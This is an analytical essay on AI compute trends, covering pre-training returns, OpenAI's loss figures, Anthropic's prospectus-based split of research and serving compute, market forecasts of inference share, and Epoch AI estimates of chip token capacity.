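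Nesov's point removes much of the evidence for diminishing returns, but it supports Ord's claim that compute was growing more slowly. Nesov and Ord mostly disagree about how much each tenfold increase in compute helps in practice, and neither GPT-4.5 nor Grok 4 settles that. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without the RL that made smaller models good at reasoning, so users were comparing models that differed in both size and training method. A ranking of finished products likewise reflects both pre-training and everything a company does afterwards.

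### Data, chips and the lure of RL

Ord suggests the benefit may have fallen because companies had already trained on all the books and were left with material like Reddit comments. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer that had used 15 trillion tokens would need 150 trillion for a run with 100 times the compute. Reflection had only about 14 trillion distinct tokens for Beam.

Scarce data need not reduce spending on compute, because a company can use inference compute to run large models that write or filter training text, as Anthropic reportedly did with Claude 3.5 Opus. This is easiest for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. It helps less with knowledge that nobody has written down, so a shortage of data could still limit what pre-training adds in some fields.

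Chips were a firmer limit for a time. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI began one year with about 500,000 GPUs, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP that year would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Repeating GPT-4's run with 100 times the compute would have taken about 800,000 H100s for months. Josh You thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" to tie up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, because the company also needed them for customers and experiments.

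The limit had loosened by December 2025. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre could by then complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. A run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have taken it about five months. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. That is close to the rate at which training compute grew from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Longer runs supplied about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but companies can't lengthen them indefinitely.

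A chip shortage explains why nobody trained a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2024, but not why OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller than a model it had already trained. The better explanation for that choice is that RL offered gains for relatively little compute, which OpenAI knew early. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the first results that gave the company confidence in scaling up reasoning models came in mid-2023, only months after GPT-4's release. From then on, chips used to train a bigger base model couldn't be used for RL, which seemed more promising.

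If pre-training paused because of RL gains and because chips arrived late, it should pick up once RL has become expensive and the new data centres open. More chips would make little difference if returns had collapsed or data had run out.

### OpenAI's record of prediction error

In November 2026 OpenAI released figures that help to separate these possibilities. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity (average prediction error, or loss) of its base models. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured this on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. This means that GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token about a 40% chance and the recent model about 47%.

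In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. The lack of change before GPT-5.3 confirms that OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. GPT-4.5's lower loss shows that more pre-training was still improving prediction then, although the model did not impress users.

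Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If the new tokens hold more text on average, each is harder to predict, and a better model can have the same loss as a worse one. That could hide some improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 among models that use the newer tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, though the amount of held-out code is small.

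Microsoft has since tested its own MAI-2 base model on the same code and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Because a second company has now reached a loss well below GPT-4's, the fall is less likely to be due to something peculiar to OpenAI's training data.

The recent fall in loss is hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-training had reached its limit or that data had run out, at least for code. It is weaker evidence about the benefit of more compute, because OpenAI credits the improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and doesn't separate the two. Ord's claim is about the benefit of adding chips, and he explicitly excludes gains from better methods, so a fall that came mainly from research would not contradict him.

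A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into a more useful model. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without changing its loss. It also reports that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to one with a loss of about 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts this account but doubts it shows that the lower loss caused the improvement, because RL and other methods were improving at the same time.

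### The next runs

Other developers were also planning larger base models in 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that the next generation of leading models would need "much larger base models" and that Google was training Gemini 4, but he gave no figure for the compute (9to5Google, 2026). SemiAnalysis, which had defended large runs in 2024, reported in 2026 that OpenAI had overcome its problems with pre-training and was working on a much larger model. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next training run to use 400,000 GPUs, four times as many as GPT-6 Astra used, according to Infobae. Huang sells the chips and gave no starting date, so his forecast is better evidence of ambition than of a settled plan.

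Outsiders have even less evidence about Anthropic's models. Claude Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, which could mean it was a much larger model, or just that Anthropic had few chips to run it on and few competitors. Counting releases doesn't help much either. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, with different safeguards, so they represent a single training run.

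The best evidence that Anthropic still invests in pre-training is that it plans to pre-train its next model. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of that run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he says the company wants to improve the security of the model's parameters and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

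Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either date, but notes that the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share offering prospectus, filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus described the run as pre-training for a new frontier base model and warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that expected all its gains to come from RL would have little reason to treat the delay as a serious setback.

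The announcement doesn't give the size of the run or its share of Anthropic's compute. Customers might not have noticed the postponement, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A developer can keep releasing new versions during a long gap between pre-training runs by further training an existing base model.

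## What company accounts show about research and serving costs

Anthropic's accounts show roughly how it divides compute between research and customers, though it hasn't published the cost of its next pre-training run. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first publish a prospectus, which sets out its costs. MiniMax and Z.ai published theirs before joining the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Anthropic published its own on 26 October. OpenAI has filed a prospectus confidentially but won't list its shares in 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), so the figures for OpenAI still come from estimates and leaks.

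| Company | Period | R&D compute | Serving compute | Serving's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5bn | about $1.8bn | about 26% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | roughly equal to serving | roughly equal to R&D | roughly 50% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | at least $1.20bn | at most $1.14bn | at most 49% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | at least $5.93bn | at most $3.02bn | at most 34% |
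| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | – | – |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | – | – |

Serving here includes free users as well as paying customers. The 2024 figures for OpenAI are Epoch AI's estimates, and the Anthropic figures come from Tom's Hardware's analysis of the prospectus. Denain and Wu, whose analysis covers only R&D compute, took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from the companies' listing documents.

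OpenAI's 2025 split between research and serving is the least certain entry. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute spending at about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple the year before, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. An even split would put research and serving at about $8 billion each. Serving would then have grown more than fourfold in a year and research by about two-thirds, so research's share would have fallen even though its budget rose.

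The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that they show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. These totals don't separate research compute from serving. The payments to Microsoft don't either, because they cover computing for both as well as a share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI has not published a split for 2026.

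### Deriving Anthropic's split from its prospectus

Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026) gives matching totals. Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and serving. The cost is split across three lines of the accounts. Cost of revenue covers running Claude for paying customers. R&D covers training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing also includes some compute, and seems to include the cost of free access.

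Tom's Hardware estimated the split by subtraction. Anthropic's cost of revenue was $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026. If all of that was compute, paying customers accounted for 27% of the $8.95 billion. That share is an upper limit, because cost of revenue can also include items such as payment fees and customer support. Tom's Hardware then estimated that free access cost at most $640 million. Subtracting both amounts leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use.

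The same method gives a quite different result for the first half of 2025. Cost of revenue was $1.02 billion, or 44% of compute spending, and free access cost at most $119 million. That leaves at least $1.20 billion, or about 51%, for training, research and internal use.

Paying customers' share probably did fall, although the exact percentages are uncertain. The figures show only that the upper limit on the share fell. But for the share itself to have stayed the same, about $400 million of the cost of revenue in early 2025, or some 40% of it, would have to have been something other than compute, while a year later all of the cost of revenue would have to have been compute. That seems very unlikely for a company whose main cost of making a sale is running the model.

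On these estimates, training, research and internal use accounted for about $4.7 billion of the $6.6 billion increase in Anthropic's compute spending. Its revenue grew 14-fold, from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion, while the cost of serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold. After paying for serving, Anthropic had 12 cents left from each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 85 cents a year later.

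Comparing research and serving costs in the same six months also makes research look larger, because most of a model's customers arrive after the research that produced it. If the gap is about a year, which is only a guess, the fair comparison is between research in the first half of 2025, which cost at least $1.2 billion, and serving in the first half of 2026, which cost at most $3 billion. Serving's share could then be as high as 72%.

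### The third quarter of 2026

On 2 November Anthropic amended the prospectus to add its results for July to September. Revenue rose to $16.96 billion, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Compute and infrastructure spending rose faster, from about $5.6 billion to $9.86 billion. This spending was 58% of revenue, up from 48% (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

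Anthropic therefore had $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, down from just over $2. This ratio counts research compute, whereas a gross margin compares revenue only with the cost of making the sales. The ratio therefore falls when Anthropic trains more, even if every customer is as profitable as before.

The quarter's total compute spending doesn't show whether the share spent on serving paying customers rose or fell. If serving them cost the same proportion of revenue as in the first half of the year, it came to about $2.5 billion, or 25% of compute spending. If Anthropic instead spent the whole increase since the second quarter on serving them, that share rose to about 61%.

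There is some reason to expect a rise, because Anthropic bought about half of the quarter's compute under short-term commitments, which it tends to use when demand outgrows the capacity it has ordered in advance. But all of its compute is in one pool, so chips bought to relieve a shortage could have gone to research or freed other chips for it. Short-term capacity also costs more, so some of the increase in spending came from higher prices rather than more computation.

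These results are weaker evidence than annual accounts because auditors have not checked them. The prospectus can also still change. Anthropic warns on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, that the information is incomplete and that no regulator has confirmed its accuracy.

Over a longer period, Anthropic's total compute spending has changed much more than the way the company divides it. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts the 2023 total at $433 million. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), spending reached $7.33 billion in 2025, about three times the 2024 figure, and $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If total spending grows fourfold in a year, research's share could fall from two-thirds to one-third and the research budget would still double.

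### Why OpenAI and Anthropic moved in opposite directions

Serving's share of compute rose at OpenAI from about a quarter in 2024 to about half in 2025, but fell at Anthropic from at most 49% in the first half of 2025 to at most 34% a year later. The two periods barely overlap, and both companies may have divided their compute almost evenly between research and serving in 2025. OpenAI could also have moved back towards research in 2026, when its compute budget roughly tripled. Still, the figures show that the two largest independent AI companies haven't shifted compute from research to serving in the same way.

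A chip shortage is part of the explanation for Anthropic. "We have consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", the company writes in its prospectus, as quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). It had bought much of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, before it knew how many customers it would have. Some customers couldn't use Claude as much as they wanted, so Anthropic's spending on serving understates demand.

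Despite the shortage, Anthropic could have moved chips from research to customers. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on serving paying customers brought in almost $7 of revenue, yet it spent about twice as much on training, research and internal use. Some of that research may have been hard to interrupt, and some customers may have needed capacity only at busy times of day. Even so, the split suggests that Anthropic expected research to be worth more than the sales it was giving up.

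Free users probably explain part of the difference between the two companies. A very large number of people use ChatGPT without paying, and serving costs grow with their number even when revenue doesn't. Anthropic earns much of its revenue from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Many of these businesses pay per token. Free access took at most 7% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, compared with at most 5% a year earlier, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic's serving share fell.

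Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold, so revenue per dollar of that cost rose about sixfold. More efficient serving helps to explain this, but Anthropic hasn't said how much of the rise came from cheaper computation, busier chips or customers willing to pay more. It did say that Opus 5.5, released in September, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, without reducing Anthropic's margins. If margins held, the cost of running the model must have fallen by about as much as the price.

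Lower prices also mean that revenue understates the growth in use. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, the same use would have raised revenue by about 52% instead of 47%. A company can therefore produce many more tokens for customers while spending a smaller share of its money on serving them.

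#### Sales through cloud partners

The hardest explanation to test concerns sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, written before Anthropic published its prospectus, explains that Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue and treats the partner's share as a sales and marketing cost. If a partner runs Claude on its own chips and recovers the expense from its share, some of the cost of serving Claude appears under sales and marketing instead of compute.

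This could make a large difference. Partner fees and marketing together were $3.1 billion, or about 19% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first half of 2026, up from $0.12 billion, or 10%, a year earlier. If all of that money paid for serving, adding it to both serving and total compute would put serving's share at no more than about 51% in each period, and the fall in that share would disappear.

That is an extreme case, since the $3.1 billion also includes advertising and the partners' profit. If half of it paid for serving, the upper limit would drop from 50% to 44%, a much smaller fall than in the table. Anthropic's shift towards research is therefore less certain than it appears from the published percentages. It is still hard to find a shift towards serving in these accounts. Either partners would have to have borne a larger cost than the extreme case allows, or the estimates for early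 2025 would have to be well above the true figures.

### How much R&D compute goes on final training runs

A large research budget doesn't necessarily mean large training runs. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

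Final runs accounted for about $480 million of OpenAI's $5 billion, $27 million of Z.ai's $216 million and $32 million of MiniMax's $141 million. They were a minority of the spending at all three companies, even though the companies differ greatly in size. The share was similar for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, at 18%, although that is a non-profit project and its figure is a share of development GPU-hours, not money.

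For MiniMax and Z.ai, the research budget comes from the companies' own documents, but the cost of final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu started from the number of operations used to train each model, either published or estimated, and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The calculation uses Nvidia's H800 chip, which can perform 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP a second. A pre-training run of 10^24 FLOP at 25% utilisation takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour.

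Denain and Wu assumed that utilisation in pre-training is mostly between 15% and 35% and that a GPU-hour costs between $1.50 and $3. The example run costs $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per GPU-hour, and $5.6 million at 15% and $3. To allow for this uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each time, they applied the same utilisation and price to every model, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. So if the assumed price is too low for one model, it is too low for all of them, and the errors don't cancel out.

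The cost of RL is less certain, because Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. At 1% utilisation, the same operations cost five times as much as at 5%. The discrepancy matters little for a model with a small RL run but could noticeably change the estimate for one that relied heavily on RL.

The share of MiniMax's R&D compute that went to final runs depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Without them it falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because Denain and Wu removed the cost of training Hailuo but couldn't remove the research behind it from the total. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its disclosed R&D compute covers only services bought from other companies and leaves out hardware that it owns.

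Denain and Wu also assumed a short lag between spending and release, comparing each year of research spending with models released in a year that began one quarter later. If companies start spending on a model much earlier than that, and their budgets are growing quickly, the matching research budget is smaller than the one in the calculation, and final runs would take a larger share of it.

MiniMax's higher share may partly reflect what it learned from competitors. Anthropic has reported that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

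Anthropic's prospectus doesn't give the cost of its training runs. If final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of its R&D compute, as at the other three companies, they cost roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or 6–15% of its total compute spending. Pre-training would be only part of that cost. Most of the growth in Anthropic's research spending could therefore have gone to experiments, RL or internal use, with no increase in the size of its base models.

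These figures also make it harder to test the prediction that training and serving should cost about the same, because the result depends on how much experimental work counts as training. In 2024 OpenAI spent nearly four times as much on serving as on final training runs, but nearly three times as much on R&D as on serving. This suggests that it spent too little on training if only the final runs count, but too much if all R&D does.

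### What the accounts leave out

The R&D figures combine pre-training with RL, so Anthropic's total would be the same whether all of the added research money went to one or the other. The figures also don't separate language from other modalities. They can show whether a company is spending more on research overall, but evidence of a shift from one kind of training to another has to come from individual projects.

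The R&D figures also combine training updates with rollouts and other inference done for research. Suppose Anthropic spent $3 billion on serving in the first half of 2026 and $5.9 billion on all other compute. If a quarter of that $5.9 billion went to inference, serving and research inference together would make up half of the company's compute spending. If half of it did, they would make up about two-thirds. A low serving share is therefore not evidence that Anthropic spends little on inference.

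Internal use also makes it harder to divide spending by purpose, since Tom's Hardware's figure of at least $5.93 billion would include ordinary office work that staff do with Claude. As more staff use agents, this amount could grow even if the research programme doesn't.

When research and serving share a pool of chips, the company also has to decide how to account for idle ones. It may keep spare capacity for the hours when most customers are active. Serving's share of costs will be higher if the company charges all of that capacity to serving than if it charges only for the hours customers use. Anthropic also records the expense as capacity becomes available, even if demand has not yet arrived. A new data centre can therefore change how a quarter's costs are divided before the company has decided how to use the chips.

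Spending is also a poor measure of how much computation each activity uses. At the utilisation rates in Denain and Wu's main text, 25% for pre-training and 10% for RL, a dollar spent on pre-training buys two and a half times as many operations as a dollar spent on RL. A company that spends equally on both would perform about 71% of the combined operations in pre-training.

The same applies to experiments, which waste more chip time than final runs do on failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of computation than of spending. If they make up 10% of R&D spending and reach 35% utilisation while everything else reaches 15%, they account for about 21% of the operations.

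## Market-wide estimates of inference demand and capacity

Company accounts cover only a few AI developers, and Anthropic's show more spending on research than on serving customers. Commentators on the AI industry as a whole, however, often claim that inference now takes most of the world's AI compute. The figures behind this claim are mostly forecasts by consulting and market research firms, and these forecasts measure different things.

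### Where the forecasts come from

The consulting firm Deloitte puts inference at a third of all AI compute in 2023, half in 2025 and about two-thirds in 2026. The only source it cites for these shares is the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), an opinion article by Rodrigo Liang, the head of the AI hardware company SambaNova. Liang writes that training outweighed inference by about 2 to 1 in 2023, and that an "emerging consensus" expected the two to be equal in 2025 and inference to lead from 2026. The article gives no data for these claims and doesn't mention two-thirds, which Deloitte seems to have extrapolated itself. Liang also writes of "workloads", which could mean jobs, chip time or arithmetic operations, whereas Deloitte's shares are of compute.

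Deloitte also does not make clear how it classifies reinforcement learning. It defines inference as using models to answer questions from businesses and consumers, which would exclude rollouts, but it describes post-training as a mix of training and inference. Deloitte repeats an estimate from Nvidia that post-training as a whole takes 30 times as much compute as the original training of a model. If that estimate were right, moving post-training between the training and inference categories could reverse the result.

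Gartner (2026), a market research firm, forecasts that spending on inference will pass spending on training in 2026, with $23.3 billion going to inference and $19 billion to training. Inference would make up 55% of the total that year and 59% in 2027. (The release's summary wrongly presents the 55% as a growth rate.) These figures cover only AI-optimised infrastructure as a service, in which a customer rents machines from a cloud company and runs its own software on them. They exclude spending on chips that companies such as Google and Meta own and use themselves.

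Gartner forecasts a total market of $42.3 billion, less than the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI alone has committed to spending on compute in 2026. The forecast must therefore leave out much of the compute that the leading labs rent. Gartner analyst Hardeep Singh told CIO Dive that inference means trained models producing responses, recommendations and decisions in real time, so the category also includes non-language models.

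The 55% doesn't appear to be a measurement either. In an earlier forecast, Gartner (2025) expected the market to reach $37.5 billion in 2026, with $20.6 billion going to inference. The later forecast raised the total by 13% but left inference's share at 55%. Training spending would still rise by about 77% in 2026, even as its share fell, if half of the $21.5 billion spent in 2025 went to training, as the earlier forecast implies.

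Two other forecasts give inference a smaller share in 2026 than Deloitte does. McKinsey's *The future AI workload*, which measures the electrical power that data centres need, expects training to grow from 23.1 gigawatts in 2025 to 62.2 in 2030, and inference from 20.9 to 93.3. If each grows by a constant percentage a year, they will be equal in 2026. The lowest estimate comes from 451 Research, part of S&P Global, which puts inference at 34% of AI infrastructure spending in 2026 and 46% by 2030. It appears in *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026), a press release from WEKA, which sells storage systems for inference and so had no reason to prefer a low number.

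| Forecast | What it divides | Inference in 2025 | Inference in 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | All AI compute | 50% | about 67% | – |
| Gartner | Spending on rented AI infrastructure | about 50% | 55% | 59% in 2027 |
| McKinsey | Power for AI in data centres | 48% | about 50%, if growth is constant | 60% in 2030 |
| 451 Research, in WEKA | AI infrastructure spending | – | 34% | 46% by 2030 |

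Inference's share rises in every forecast that covers more than one year, but the forecasts differ on whether inference already has the majority. The difference between 34% and 67% is too large for the units alone to explain.

### What the leading labs leave over

The forecasts for 2025 fit the accounts of the leading labs quite well, since OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have split their compute roughly evenly between research and serving. The forecasts for 2026 conflict with Anthropic's serving share, which was at most about a third in the first half of the year. The forecasts and the lab figures could still both be right if the labs use only a small part of the world's chips and everyone else mainly runs models.

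Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips. In September, Epoch AI published newer estimates for five labs in H100-equivalents, which express the computing power of different chips as a number of Nvidia H100 processors.

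| Lab | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but some were not yet running. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were in use and the three labs had 22% of them. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were in use and the share was 30%. Including Google and Meta raises the share to between 38% and 51% on the same assumptions. The estimates for those two companies are rough because both also use their chips for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show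 people, and Google rents many of its chips to outside customers.

If the three labs use a quarter of the world's compute and devote 40% of it to serving, everyone else would have to devote about 76% of their compute to inference for the worldwide share to reach Deloitte's two-thirds. That is possible, because a company that rents chips to run an open model doesn't need to train anything, and some of the remaining compute serves the labs' own models. Epoch AI thinks that cloud companies' own services running OpenAI and Anthropic models could account for up to about another 5% of world compute.

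But the rest of the market also does a lot of training. Epoch AI's list of likely users includes smaller language model developers and companies that make models for recommendations, images, biology and robots. Epoch AI doesn't give a breakdown, so the 76% is only what would be needed for Deloitte's figure to hold.

The labs' share of the world's computing power is also changing. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's total and these growth rates continue, they will have 40% in two and a half years. This could change the share of compute used for inference worldwide even if no company changes how it divides its own. For example, if labs with 25% of the world's compute spend 40% of it on inference and everyone else spends 75%, inference uses 66% of compute worldwide.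 If the labs' share of compute rises to half, that figure drops to 57.5%.

### How many tokens the world's chips could produce

A more concrete approach is to estimate how much inference existing chips could do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how many tokens a second the newest Nvidia chips could generate if they served only Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for each token. The chips are the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 processors sold by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI compute, installed in racks of 72. In the basic case, every user sends an 8,000-token prompt and receives a 1,000-token answer.

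The model first reads the prompt, a stage known as prefill. It can process all 8,000 tokens at once, so the rack loads the parameters from memory only once for a whole batch of users, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per user, or about 100 milliseconds for a batch of 100. The speed of arithmetic therefore limits prefill, and the memory is mostly idle.

Writing the answer, known as decoding, works differently because each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the rack has to reload the parameters and each user's KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the model from reprocessing the earlier text. Across 1,000 tokens, loading the parameters takes 868 milliseconds, however many users share the rack, and loading the caches adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user. For 100 users, loading takes about 918 milliseconds and arithmetic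 only around 50, so memory speed limits how fast the rack can decode.

Because reading leaves the memory idle and writing leaves the arithmetic units idle, operators overlap them. The rack reads new prompts while it writes answers to earlier ones. With B users, a batch takes the longer of these two times, in milliseconds:

arithmetic: 1.5 × B

loading: 869 + 0.5 × B

With 100 users, loading takes longer, and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, the two times are equal at 1.3 seconds, and output reaches about 667,000 tokens a second. Adding more users beyond that makes each of them wait longer without raising total output. Serving therefore costs less per token when a company has enough traffic to fill its racks.

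Epoch AI then accounted for helper models that draft tokens, which speed up writing but not reading, and compared its predictions with 111 real tests of a closely related model. From these tests, it inferred that chips reach about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised memory speed, partly because they spend time passing data to each other. This correction lowered the estimate for one GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

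The 27,000 GB200 racks could therefore produce about 11 billion tokens a second, and the GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion. The total falls to 6 billion with prompts of 25,000 tokens, typical of agents that write code, and to 0.5 billion with prompts of 128,000 tokens. Much of this drop comes from processing the longer prompts. If prompt tokens count too, capacity falls from about 180 billion tokens a second in the basic case to about 65 billion with the longest prompts.

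The lowest figure may be too low for agents. Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange, in which the model processes the whole prompt from scratch. An agent working through many steps of a task can keep most of the earlier text in its cache. In a benchmark of coding agents by Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) of SemiAnalysis, more than 95% of the needed text was already cached. The choice of model also adds uncertainty. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is much smaller than GPT-5.5, and the same chips would produce fewer tokens with a larger model.

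### Whether demand is outrunning supply

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. This matches the growth in total arithmetic capacity, which eventually sets the limit because total memory bandwidth grows faster, at 4.1-fold a year. Demand for tokens seems to grow about tenfold a year, judging from Google's figures and a worldwide estimate by the research group Exponential View.

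Current demand is harder to estimate. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, which probably includes prompts. If there are eight prompt tokens for every token written, Google's models write about 130 million a second. Exponential View's worldwide total is about 5 billion tokens a second, or roughly 0.6 billion written tokens on the same assumption. That is about 3% of the 20 billion the chips could produce in the basic case. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, demand would catch up with supply in a little over three years.

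Heavy use by programmers could bring the shortage sooner. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI estimates included about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough to buy about 25 million written tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer who uses AI daily matched one of these levels, they would together need between 0.2 and 4 billion tokens a second. Chips handling 128,000-token prompts could not supply the upper end of that range. However, these are some of the most intensive users in the world, and the Apple figure is a spending limit rather than actual use.

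The calculation also assumes that all the chips serve customers. If the owners used half of them for research, the 20 billion would become 10 billion. A shortage can therefore appear well before demand reaches the theoretical capacity, and there were signs of one in 2026. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic cut its users' quotas at busy times.

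Rapid growth in tokens is weak evidence that inference is taking a larger share of compute. If the number of tokens grows tenfold in a year while the average compute per token falls to a third, inference compute grows only 3.3-fold, about as fast as supply, and inference's share stays the same. Such a fall in compute per token is plausible because the price of a fixed level of performance has dropped about 13-fold a year, but users also move to larger models and longer prompts as costs fall. The token counts don't separate these changes or show what size of model produced the tokens.

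### Capacity for agents

The usual measure of a chip is how many operations it can perform per second, which is a poor guide to how fast it can write an answer. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each request involves 262,000 tokens already in the model's cache and about 1,000 new ones.

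Because there is so little new text to process, memory matters far more than in the earlier estimate's basic case. By this measure, one GB300 can do eight times as much as an H200, an Nvidia chip from the previous generation, although its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to all AI chips sold to date. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, supplied about 73% of the agent capacity but only half of the arithmetic capacity.

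These figures describe what the hardware could do in theory. When Epoch AI checked the index against a newer Kimi model, a GB300 achieved about half of the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because the move to Blackwell brought an unusually large improvement. Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, should have about 2.2 times the GB300's agent capacity per chip. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, already below the 4.6-fold rate.

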